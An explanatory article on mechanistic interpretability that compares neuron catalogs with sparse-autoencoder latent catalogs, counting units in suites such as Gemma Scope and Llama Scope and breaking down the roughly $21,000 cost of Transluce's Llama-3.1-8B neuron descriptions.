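# The cost of describing every neuron versus every dictionary feature in a language model

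## What does it mean to describe every part of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts well, so researchers have to find out afterward what its parts do. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to do this, and one of its projects is to write a short description in ordinary English of every part of a chosen kind. Other language models write the descriptions because there are far too many parts for people to describe.

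Researchers have built catalogs of both neurons and dictionary latents. Neurons are part of the model, so its architecture determines how many there are. Latents come from separate, smaller networks that researchers train on the model's internal activity, and a lab can make as many as it can afford, sometimes tens of millions. A latent catalog therefore has a large training cost that a neuron catalog doesn't, and it often has many more entries, but latents may be easier to describe well.

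### Tokens, layers and neurons

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the bookkeeping for layer *i* like this:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here *a* is the output of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and *m* is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block, which works on one token at a time. The running sum *r* is the residual stream. Every later layer takes it as input, and at the end the model converts it into a score for each possible next token.

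An activation is any number the model computes while processing a particular token, unlike a weight, which stays the same for all text. The MLP block expands its input vector into a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each entry of the hidden vector is a neuron, so a neuron has one activation per token.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a large body of chat and web text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. For one neuron, they kept the excerpts on which its activation peaked, called its exemplars. One is a request for a Python function that computes an upper confidence bound, another lists the hyperparameters of Q-learning, and a third concerns steering a vehicle with off-policy learning. All three are about reinforcement learning, which trains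 a system by reward. A language model called the explainer used exemplars like these to write the description "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by a few sample words. A human expert wrote much the same description.

To check a description, another model, called the simulator, uses it to predict the neuron's activation at each token in some fresh excerpts. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The explainer's description of the reinforcement-learning neuron scored 0.83 and the human's scored 0.74. Scores can distinguish between descriptions that look equally plausible. For neuron 8,883 in layer 31, the exemplars include a shareholder notice in capitals, a bug report and some Russian text. One candidate description, about technical information and official documentation, scored 0.01.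 Another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

Llama's neurons have one more complication, which matters for the bill. If *z* is the vector entering the MLP block, Choi and colleagues give the activation of neuron *i* as

$$\phi_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_i^1 \cdot z)\,(w_i^2 \cdot z)$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and the two *w* vectors are learned weights. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative. One neuron has its most positive activations on phrases like "east coast" and "eastern sierra", and its most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. Each side is a polarity, and each can get its own exemplars and description.

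### Why one neuron often has several meanings

The reinforcement-learning neuron is relatively easy to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder case, a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A short description probably couldn't capture all of this. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are common in language models, although the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same layer can also contain neurons with a single meaning.

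The best-known explanation is superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Korean. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that a network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature gets a direction spread across many neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because the angles are not exact, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays low if features are rare, because few are active at the same time.

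Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

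A neuron can respond to several unrelated features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models with such sparse activity that superposition was impossible, and the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. They explained this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favors the neuron that fires for two features. The team then stopped trying to build models whose neurons each represent one feature, and instead looked for feature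 directions in an ordinary model after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding those directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma 2 models, define one with two equations:

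$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The input *x* is a vector of *n* activations at one token, taken from a layer's attention output, MLP output or residual stream. To encode it, the SAE multiplies *x* by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset. This produces *M* numbers, where *M* is the width of the dictionary and is much larger than *n*. The function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. For σ, Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold for each entry, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets values below it to zero. To decode, the SAE multiplies each nonzero value by its column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, which is a direction in the original activation space, then adds up the results and another offset. The output, x̂, should be close to *x*.

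Those *M* columns are the dictionary, and each entry is a latent. Many papers use the term "feature", but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" because it distinguishes what the SAE learned from the concepts that the language model supposedly uses, and the two may not match. A latent's value in *f(x)* serves the same purpose in a catalog as a neuron's activation, except that it is never negative.

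Training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of active latents, so a higher λ makes activity sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. A transcoder has the same kind of dictionary, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input.

Many latents make sense to people, even though nothing in this formula rewards that. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents and argue that the typical one is interpretable. The nonprofit lab EleutherAI later built a pipeline for describing latents in bulk. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a latent that activates on phrases about returning, retreating and circling back. The explainer's description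 begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Like a neuron's, the latent's catalog entry contains exemplars, a description and a score.

The pipeline also has scores that take less compute than simulation. In detection, a model uses the description to judge whether each excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. In both, the model gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a prediction at every token.

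Researchers are again disputing whether dictionaries are needed. Arora and colleagues, some of whom work at Transluce, the nonprofit lab behind the Llama neuron catalog, point out that earlier comparisons tended to use the MLP's output instead of its hidden neurons. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to keep the model's preference for the right verb nearly intact when every other neuron was held at its average activation. SAE latents did no better. This result makes it difficult to treat neurons as merely a cheaper substitute for dictionary features, although agreement is a simple task and a small set of neurons isn't necessarily easy to describe.

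### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

OpenAI produced the first catalog on this scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe and score every MLP neuron of an older model, GPT-2 XL. This is the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, though accounts of the work often call it simply GPT-2. It has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). That July, OpenAI added a separate set of descriptions for GPT-2 Small, made by a slightly different method.

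According to Lee and colleagues, the team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and picked the five with the highest activation for each neuron. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and wrote a description of the neuron. GPT-4 also served as the simulator.

The scores were mostly poor, and Choi and colleagues put the average at 0.151. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but said most of these were "not very interesting". It also described the whole procedure as "quite compute intensive". *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that scores also fell as the model under study got larger, so a frontier model may be harder to catalog.

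Even descriptions with high scores can be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the neurons that had reached 0.8. The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions covered half of the strings that activated the neurons. The scoring method helps explain how this could happen, since it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the random excerpts, and it almost never will. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations between inputs and found no evidence that the neurons play a causal role in how the model handles the concepts in their descriptions.

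OpenAI's catalog was complete, but its descriptions were weak. The price per description is not very useful without some idea of how good the descriptions are.

### What a complete catalog is for

The main use of these descriptions is to search a model's internals by meaning. Choi and colleagues say that descriptions make it possible to retrieve neurons by concept, cluster them and edit them. Someone who sees a strange answer can look up the active neurons whose descriptions relate to a suspected cause, group them, turn their activations up or down, and see whether the answer changes. The public website Neuronpedia offers a search over 50 million latents and other vectors, either by similarity to their descriptions or by running the user's own text through a model.

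The argument for describing every unit is that a search by description can only return units that have one, and nobody knows in advance which units a future question will involve. Researchers outside Transluce do use its catalog of neuron descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) relies on it to study how the model handles ethical problems. Search results still need to be checked, however. The same paper warns that a neuron for both competitive sports and strategic competition may fire on the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the moral content, and Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

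### The cost equation

One sum covers both kinds of catalog:

> total cost = dictionary training + collecting activations + number of descriptions × (samples per description × cost per sample + scoring cost) + storage and serving

Dictionary training is the compute needed to fit the SAEs or transcoders and to generate their training activations. This term is zero for neurons.

Collecting activations means running the model over a body of text and recording where each unit is most active, to obtain exemplars. Building a latent catalog requires this pass even after the dictionaries are finished, and requires running the SAEs as well as the model. The compute required depends mainly on the amount of text and the size of the networks, and much less on the number of descriptions written.

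The number of descriptions can differ from the number of units. A neuron with two polarities may need a description for each. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's exemplars by meaning and describes each group. A latent that never activates on the collected text has no exemplars, so it gets no description.

Samples per description is the number of candidates the explainer writes before the best one is chosen. The cost per sample is the price of one attempt, either in fees for input and output tokens or in rented chip time. Prompt design affects this cost considerably. Lee and colleagues more than halved the prompt's length by showing the plain excerpt with a list of its most active tokens, instead of putting a number beside every token.

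The scoring cost is the cost of testing all the candidates for one description, by simulation, detection, fuzzing or a mixture. It is zero if a lab publishes descriptions without scoring them. Both the scoring cost and the samples are inside the brackets, so any extra work per description is multiplied by the size of the catalog.

Storage and serving covers the disks that hold the exemplars, descriptions and dictionaries, and the machines that let other people search them. Unlike the other terms, this cost continues for as long as the catalog stays online.

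## How many units does each kind of catalog contain?

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Choi and colleagues described both polarities of every neuron, which makes 917,504 descriptions. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, and chat training didn't change it. Two labs that catalog this model's neurons will have the same list, and neuron 8,883 of layer 31 will be the same unit in both.

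Neuron counts also grow more slowly than parameter counts. Llama-3.1-8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only one and a half times as many neurons, because each of its neurons has more weights.

There is no equivalent of the neuron count for latents, because the total depends on which dictionaries a lab trained and which of them the catalog includes.

### Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues report that the main release of Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, with more than 30 million latents in total. According to their table of widths, sites and layers, every layer of Gemma 2 2B has two dictionaries, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, at each of three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). Every layer of Gemma 2 9B has two at each of the same sites, with 16,384 and 131,072 latents. A few layers have extra residual-stream dictionaries, the largest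 with 1,048,576 latents. The more precise totals below are calculated from these figures and count each combination of model, layer, site and width once.

| Model | Dictionaries | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 163 | 10.5 million |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 259 | 22.6 million |
| Gemma 2 27B (3 layers covered) | 3 | 0.4 million |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version (3 layers covered) | 6 | 0.4 million |
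| Total | 431 | 33.9 million |

A set of transcoders for the 2B model brings the total to 34.4 million latents. Google DeepMind also released most dictionaries at several levels of sparsity, bringing the number of SAEs to over 2,000. If the extra versions are spread evenly across the widths, the full release has around 150 million latents.

Of the 431 dictionaries in these totals, 421 have between 16,384 and 131,072 latents. Only six have about a million, at three layers of the 2B model and three of the 9B model. The six dictionaries at an ordinary layer of the 9B model have 442,368 latents in total. At an ordinary layer of the 2B model, the total is 245,760.

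The sum passes two million only at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, where DeepMind trained dictionaries of many widths to study the effect of width. An ordinary layer of the 9B model can also reach about two million, but only if each dictionary is counted four or five times, once for each sparsity level.

Some closed models have much larger single dictionaries, which may be where the impression comes from. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists one with 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and one with 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, each at a single layer.

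### Llama-3.1-8B counted both ways

Gemma Scope and the Transluce catalog cover different models, so differences in their sizes reflect both the model and the method. Llama Scope (He et al.) avoids this problem by covering Llama-3.1-8B. It has dictionaries for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of all 32 layers, plus a transcoder for each MLP block. Each of these four types comes in two widths, 32,768 and 131,072 latents, which are 8 and 32 times the width of the model's residual stream. That makes 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 dictionaries and 20,971,520 latents.

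The full suite therefore has about 46 times as many latents as the model has neurons. The gap is smaller for a catalog that covers only part of the suite:

| What the catalog covers, across all 32 layers | Descriptions | Relative to the neuron catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, both polarities | 917,504 | 1 |
| One dictionary per layer, 32K wide | 1,048,576 | 1.1 |
| One dictionary per layer, 128K wide | 4,194,304 | 4.6 |
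| All four dictionaries per layer, 32K wide | 4,194,304 | 4.6 |
| All four dictionaries per layer, 128K wide | 16,777,216 | 18.3 |
| Everything in Llama Scope | 20,971,520 | 22.9 |

The rows with one dictionary per layer are arguably the fairer comparison, because a neuron catalog covers only the MLP blocks and one set of transcoders covers those same blocks. At the narrower width, the two catalogs are almost the same size. Most of the 21 million latents come from wider dictionaries and from dictionaries for parts of the model that the neuron catalog leaves out, such as attention.

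Llama Scope's dictionaries come from the base model, while Transluce described the chat version. Llama Scope reports that its residual-stream dictionaries worked about as well on chat histories run through the chat version, except at the last layer. A lab could probably use those dictionaries for the chat model without training new ones.

Dictionaries for this one model can have more than 131,072 latents. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page also has an MLP dictionary from EleutherAI with about 262,000.

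### Newer releases

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at three sites and a set of transcoders, all in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Four layers of each model also have dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and a residual-stream dictionary of about a million.

The paper's table lists "All" instead of the number of layers, but the layers chosen at half depth are 9, 13, 17, 24 and 31, which implies that the models have 18, 26, 34, 48 and 62 layers. At one sparsity level, this gives 182 million SAE latents and 54 million transcoder latents, or 236 million in total. Each dictionary also has a second version for the chat model, which doubles the total to about 471 million. These totals exclude the dictionaries that span several layers.

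The new release is about seven times the size of the old one, not counting the chat versions. It grew partly because it covers more models and layers, and partly because the team made the wider dictionary at each site two to four times as wide as before. An ordinary layer now has about 836,000 SAE latents, or 1.1 million with transcoders, so "a million per layer" is now roughly true as a total across eight dictionaries.

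The Qwen Team at Alibaba made a smaller suite for larger models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, but only their residual streams, in widths from 32K to 128K. Counting each width once, it has 25.8 million latents. The smallest Qwen3 model in the suite, with 1.7 billion parameters, has 28 layers and one width of 32,768, for a total of 917,504 latents. This is coincidentally the same as the number of neuron descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B.

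In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, another Alibaba team (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries for the chat version of that same small model. They trained them at three sites per layer in widths of 16K and 65K, for a total of 6.9 million latents. The two teams' counts differ by a factor of 7.5, though the models have the same architecture.

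The wider dictionaries weren't always better. At the same sparsity, replacing attention outputs with the 65K dictionary's reconstructions preserved the model's performance less reliably than using the 16K dictionary's. The team suspects that the wider dictionary had split stable latents into less consistent ones.

### Why a dictionary has no natural size

Researchers set a dictionary's width, the number of features it contains, before training starts. The evidence so far mostly suggests that extra width keeps mattering, although some researchers hoped that a wide enough dictionary would settle on the model's true list of features.

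In wider dictionaries, latents split into more specific ones. A small dictionary might have one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one has separate latents for base64 letters, base64 digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Larger dictionaries also have latents for concepts that smaller ones lack. In Llama Scope, the 128K dictionary at one layer has a latent that activates only on Brexit, while the closest match in the 32K dictionary is a general latent for historical movements.

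Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, measured how much of a larger dictionary's extra width goes to new information and how much to information a smaller dictionary already has. They took two dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536, and added latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller, one at a time. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there.

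The similarity between latents' directions predicted the result fairly well, so the team used it as a shortcut. By this measure, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents were new, including one for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 overlapped with the smaller dictionary's 768, so someone who labels both dictionaries would label many of the same ideas twice.

Wider dictionaries can also have latents for combinations of concepts. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary can describe every colored shape with six latents, two of which are active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". It can also use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training rewards sparse activity, so it may produce the nine combined latents if the dictionary has room for them. With ten colors and ten shapes, the choice is between 20 latents and 100,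 and the extra 80 descriptions add no information about the model's concepts.

Leask and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a small SAE on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. The small SAE rebuilt each latent from about four parts on average. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, German things, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These breakdowns are approximate, since the small SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The team concluded that no single width gives a unique and complete list, and that researchers should choose a width to suit the task. They tested only GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, so very large dictionaries might behave differently.

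Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyzed how severe the problem could become. In their model, training divides *N* latents among features in whatever way lowers the loss most. If every feature is either on or off, each needs only one latent, and *N* latents capture the *N* most common features. But some features may vary continuously, like a position on a circle. As more latents divide the circle into shorter arcs, the loss keeps falling slightly.

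Suppose the *i*-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, and giving a feature *n* latents reduces its loss to *n*<sup>−β</sup>. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that the dictionary finds grows as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, increasing the number of latents tenfold yields only about 6.3 times as many features. In one of the team's simulations, a single continuous feature took up most of the latents, and a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

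It's unclear whether real dictionaries do this, because nobody knows the right values of α and β. Extra latents soon stopped helping SAEs trained on artificial features that varied in strength as well as direction. If real features vary the same way, the problem may be small.

Dictionaries at the same place in a model also overlap. He, Shu and colleagues looked at 36 neighboring latents from three dictionaries at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, all related to threats to humanity. GPT-4o labeled four of them "COVID-19" and another "Coronavirus". When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, they also kept picking up latents for roughly the same concept at different layers, and had to write a procedure to skip the repeats. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of Gemma Scope's latents probably overlap. The number of different concepts must be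 lower than the 33.9 million entries, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

Dictionaries of the same width can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131K features each on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights. The dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. A lab that retrained a suite like Llama Scope would probably need new descriptions for most of its features.

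The latents that change from run to run may not matter much individually. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. The unstable latents fall within the same regions of activation space in every run, which suggests they are not pure noise. But each run divides those regions differently, so it is hard to treat any one of these latents as a part of the model in the way that a neuron is.

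### Latents that rarely fire

Latents that never fire get no description, so a dictionary's width is only an upper limit on its catalog entries. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text, in pieces of 256 tokens, through Gemma 2 9B and its 131K-latent dictionaries. On average, 15% of a layer's latents never fired, and another 15% fired between 1 and 200 times. In one dictionary of this width, that is about 19,700 latents with no exemplars and about 19,700 more with relatively few.

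Neurons do not have this problem. Llama's formula gives a neuron a nonzero value at nearly every token, so it always has excerpts on which it is most active, even if those excerpts have nothing obvious in common.

Most of the silent latents were not dead, however. The share of latents that never fired dropped from 15% to 5% when the team used pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionaries. It dropped to 1% when the team kept the original short length but used text from the Pile, a collection closer to the dictionaries' training data. The Pile text also halved the share that fired fewer than 200 times, to 15%. So a team can gain thousands of entries per dictionary by changing the text, without further training.

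In the 16K dictionary for the same model, about 10% of latents fired fewer than 200 times on the web text, compared with 30% in the 131K dictionary. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionary learned more latents specific to its training data. Similarly, Lieberum and colleagues compared six widths at one layer and found that most latents fired less often as the dictionary got wider.

Developers try to limit the number of silent latents during training. He, Shu and colleagues considered it satisfactory if about 10% of a dictionary's latents stayed inactive over 100,000 tokens, a much shorter test in which many rare latents would not fire. The Qwen Team reports negligibly few dead latents in almost all of its dictionaries. But it trained them on in-house text, and a latent that fires there can still be silent on the public text that an outside labeling team would use.

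## What did it cost to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B?

Choi and colleagues at Transluce put the cost of their catalog at about $0.046 per neuron, or $21,125 for all 458,752 neurons. Each neuron has two descriptions, so each description cost about 2.3 cents. EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would have cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million latents, or 13 cents each. Transluce used small fine-tuned models instead of the large general ones used in earlier work, so it could afford to write each description 25 times and keep the best.

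### From raw text to a description

The first step is to find exemplars. The team took chat text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million conversations with chatbots, and web text from a 10-billion-token subset of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Excerpts are up to 95 tokens long. Each web excerpt begins with the standard 30-token opening of a Llama chat, so the model processes the web text as if a user had typed it.

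The team split the excerpts into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for a final test. It collected exemplars for both polarities from each part.

Next, the explainer gets 10 to 20 of a neuron's exemplars, with double braces around the most active tokens, and writes a one-line description. It does this 25 times for each polarity (best-of-*k* sampling with *k* = 25). The exemplars change between attempts because choosing the best description helps only if the descriptions differ.

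The simulator then scores each candidate on 25 new excerpts, of which 20 are the neuron's top excerpts from the second part of the text and five are random. The random excerpts lower the score of a description that is too broad. The candidate with the highest score goes into the catalog.

Scoring this many candidates was impractical with the older kind of simulator, a general-purpose language model that works from a prompt. Such a model has to be large to do the task, and its prompt needs extra tokens to hold the predictions. Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training it further on examples of this one task. They didn't yet have accurate descriptions to pair with real activations, so they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates for about 2,100 neurons, used it to rank the candidates for another 2,000, and trained a second simulator on the highest-ranked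 candidates.

They improved the explainer in a similar way. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each polarity of 2,000 neurons. The team kept the best of each 50 and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to write that description on its first attempt. This is distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the results of a more expensive search. The fine-tuned model then wrote the candidates for the whole catalog.

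In a second round of distillation, Transluce used the catalog's descriptions of 8,000 neurons to train an explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. The catalog still contains GPT-4o mini's descriptions because Transluce could produce them faster through OpenAI's pay-per-use API than with the smaller model on its own GPUs. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) later trained five models, including Llama-3.1-8B itself, to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B.

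### The bill

Choi and colleagues list the tokens, the GPU hours and two costs, $15,951.40 for the API and $5,174 for simulation. The other figures in this table are calculated from theirs:

| Item | Amount | Cost | Cents per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the explainer | 50.79 billion tokens | $15,237 | 1.66 |
| Text the explainer wrote | 0.595 billion tokens | $714 | 0.08 |
| Simulation | 2,891 GPU hours | $5,174 | 0.56 |
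| Total | | $21,125 | 2.30 |

The split between input and output comes from a price table in *Tracking the finetuning cost*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. It lists fine-tuned GPT-4o mini at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. With the token counts in millions, these prices reproduce the API bill to the cent:

$$50{,}790.957 \times 0.30 + 595.098 \times 1.20 = 15{,}951.40$$

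Transluce seems to have paid the full list price for every token. The fine-tuned model costs twice as much to run as the ordinary GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* page lists at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

There were 22.9 million candidates (917,504 × 25). For each one, the explainer received about 2,200 tokens and wrote 26 tokens on average. The prompt's 10 to 20 exemplars, at 95 tokens each, total 950 to 1,900 tokens, so they probably make up most of it, with instructions and braces making up the rest. Each candidate cost about 0.07 cents to write and 0.02 cents to score.

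The explainer reads about 85 tokens for every token it writes, and this reading makes up 72% of the total cost. The most direct way to lower the cost of the catalog would be to show the explainer fewer or shorter excerpts, since asking for shorter descriptions would save almost nothing.

Transluce could also have cut the input bill from $15,237 to about $610 by having the explainer write all 25 candidates from a single prompt, because it would then have paid for the exemplars once per description instead of 25 times. But the candidates would probably have been more alike, which the team varied the prompts to avoid.

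The simulation bill works out to $1.79 per GPU hour. Choi and colleagues report elsewhere that scoring one description for every neuron would take 116 GPU hours. Multiplying that by 25 gives 2,900 hours, close to the 2,891 on the bill. Since each score uses 25 excerpts, the simulator processed about 573 million excerpts, or 55 per second on each GPU.

Prices have fallen since 2024. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list from late 2026 lists a small model, gpt-6-luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $5,400, a third of what Transluce paid.

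That price doesn't include fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. A new lab that wants to repeat the recipe would now have to either fine-tune an open model, as Transluce did in its second round of distillation, or use an explainer without fine-tuning.

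Choi and colleagues don't give a price for a catalog made with their Llama-based explainer. Processing 50.8 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model should take around 1,800 A100 GPU-hours, assuming two operations per parameter for each token and chips running at 40% of their peak speed. At $1.79 per GPU-hour, that is about $3,200, plus the cost of generating the descriptions. The open model would probably have been much cheaper than the API, but the team would have needed more GPU time than it wanted to use.

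### What the published figure leaves out

The $0.046 covers writing and scoring descriptions, but not finding the exemplars. Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to the project's code, reports that finding them took around 64 hours on two A100s. At the same $1.79 per GPU hour, those 128 hours cost about $229, or 1% of the bill.

It's a little unclear how much text this covers, but the team probably drew only a small sample from the FineWeb subset's 10 billion tokens. They used equal numbers of web and chat excerpts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has only about a million conversations. The guide's example command processes a million excerpts for one of the three parts, and three parts of that size would have 285 million tokens.

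Other readings don't change the conclusion much. If the 64 hours cover only one part of the text, all three parts would cost about $690. One pass over the full 10 billion tokens would cost about $640, assuming the same GPU speed as before. Collecting neuron activations is cheap because the model computes them all anyway.

The total also excludes the cost of training the simulator and the explainer, which was probably small. The two rounds of simulator training used about 117,000 short sequences, which would take a few GPU hours. The 200,000 candidates that the base explainer wrote for distillation would have cost about $70 to write and $45 to score. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on the 4,000 winning candidates took around 9 million training tokens. Even at $25 per million, the price of fine-tuning the larger GPT-4o, this would have cost about $220. It may have been free, since OpenAI's *Fine-tuning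 now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced 2 million free training tokens a day for GPT-4o mini through September 23, 2024, a month before Transluce published the catalog.

Storing the exemplars takes 427 GB, or about 465 KB per description. Searches can also require more language-model processing. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Transluce's interface groups active neurons by having GPT-4o mini shorten their descriptions, converting the shortened text into vectors and clustering these. It then generates a title for each cluster but doesn't check the titles against the neurons' activations.

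The largest cost missing from the bill is almost certainly staff time. Six people wrote the report, and they had to build the pipeline, fine-tune the models and try prompts they didn't end up using. Nobody has published their hours, but a few months of one researcher's salary could easily exceed the whole bill of $21,125, while the missing computing costs seem to add up to less than $1,500. A second lab could avoid much of this work by reusing Transluce's code. The code currently requires the simulator to share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with the model under study, so a lab cataloging a different family of models would have to train its own simulator.

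### What 25 samples bought

More samples give better descriptions, but the gains shrink quickly. Choi and colleagues plotted the average score of the best candidate against the number of candidates for 2,000 neurons. The scores followed a power law that rises toward a ceiling, which has the form

$$s(k) = s_\infty - b\,k^{-c}$$

Here *s(k)* is the average score of the best of *k* candidates, *s*<sub>∞</sub> is the ceiling, and *b* and *c* are positive constants. Each time *k* doubles, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same fraction. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 samples predicted the scores for 26 to 50, so a lab could run a small pilot and estimate the score a larger budget would produce.

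The cost, by comparison, grows linearly with *k*, the number of candidates per description. Generating and scoring one more candidate for every description in the catalog costs about $845, so doubling *k* from 25 to 50 would raise the total to about $42,000.

Distillation was a better use of money than more sampling. According to the fitted curve, the base GPT-4o mini would need about 150 samples to match the distilled version with 50. For the full catalog, 50 samples from the distilled model would cost about $42,000, even at double the price per token, while 150 from the base model would cost about $79,000 if the prompts were equally long. The cost difference would be larger in practice because the base model's prompts also contained a worked example. The distilled model's curve also has a higher ceiling, so extra sampling from the base model can't fully make up the difference in quality.

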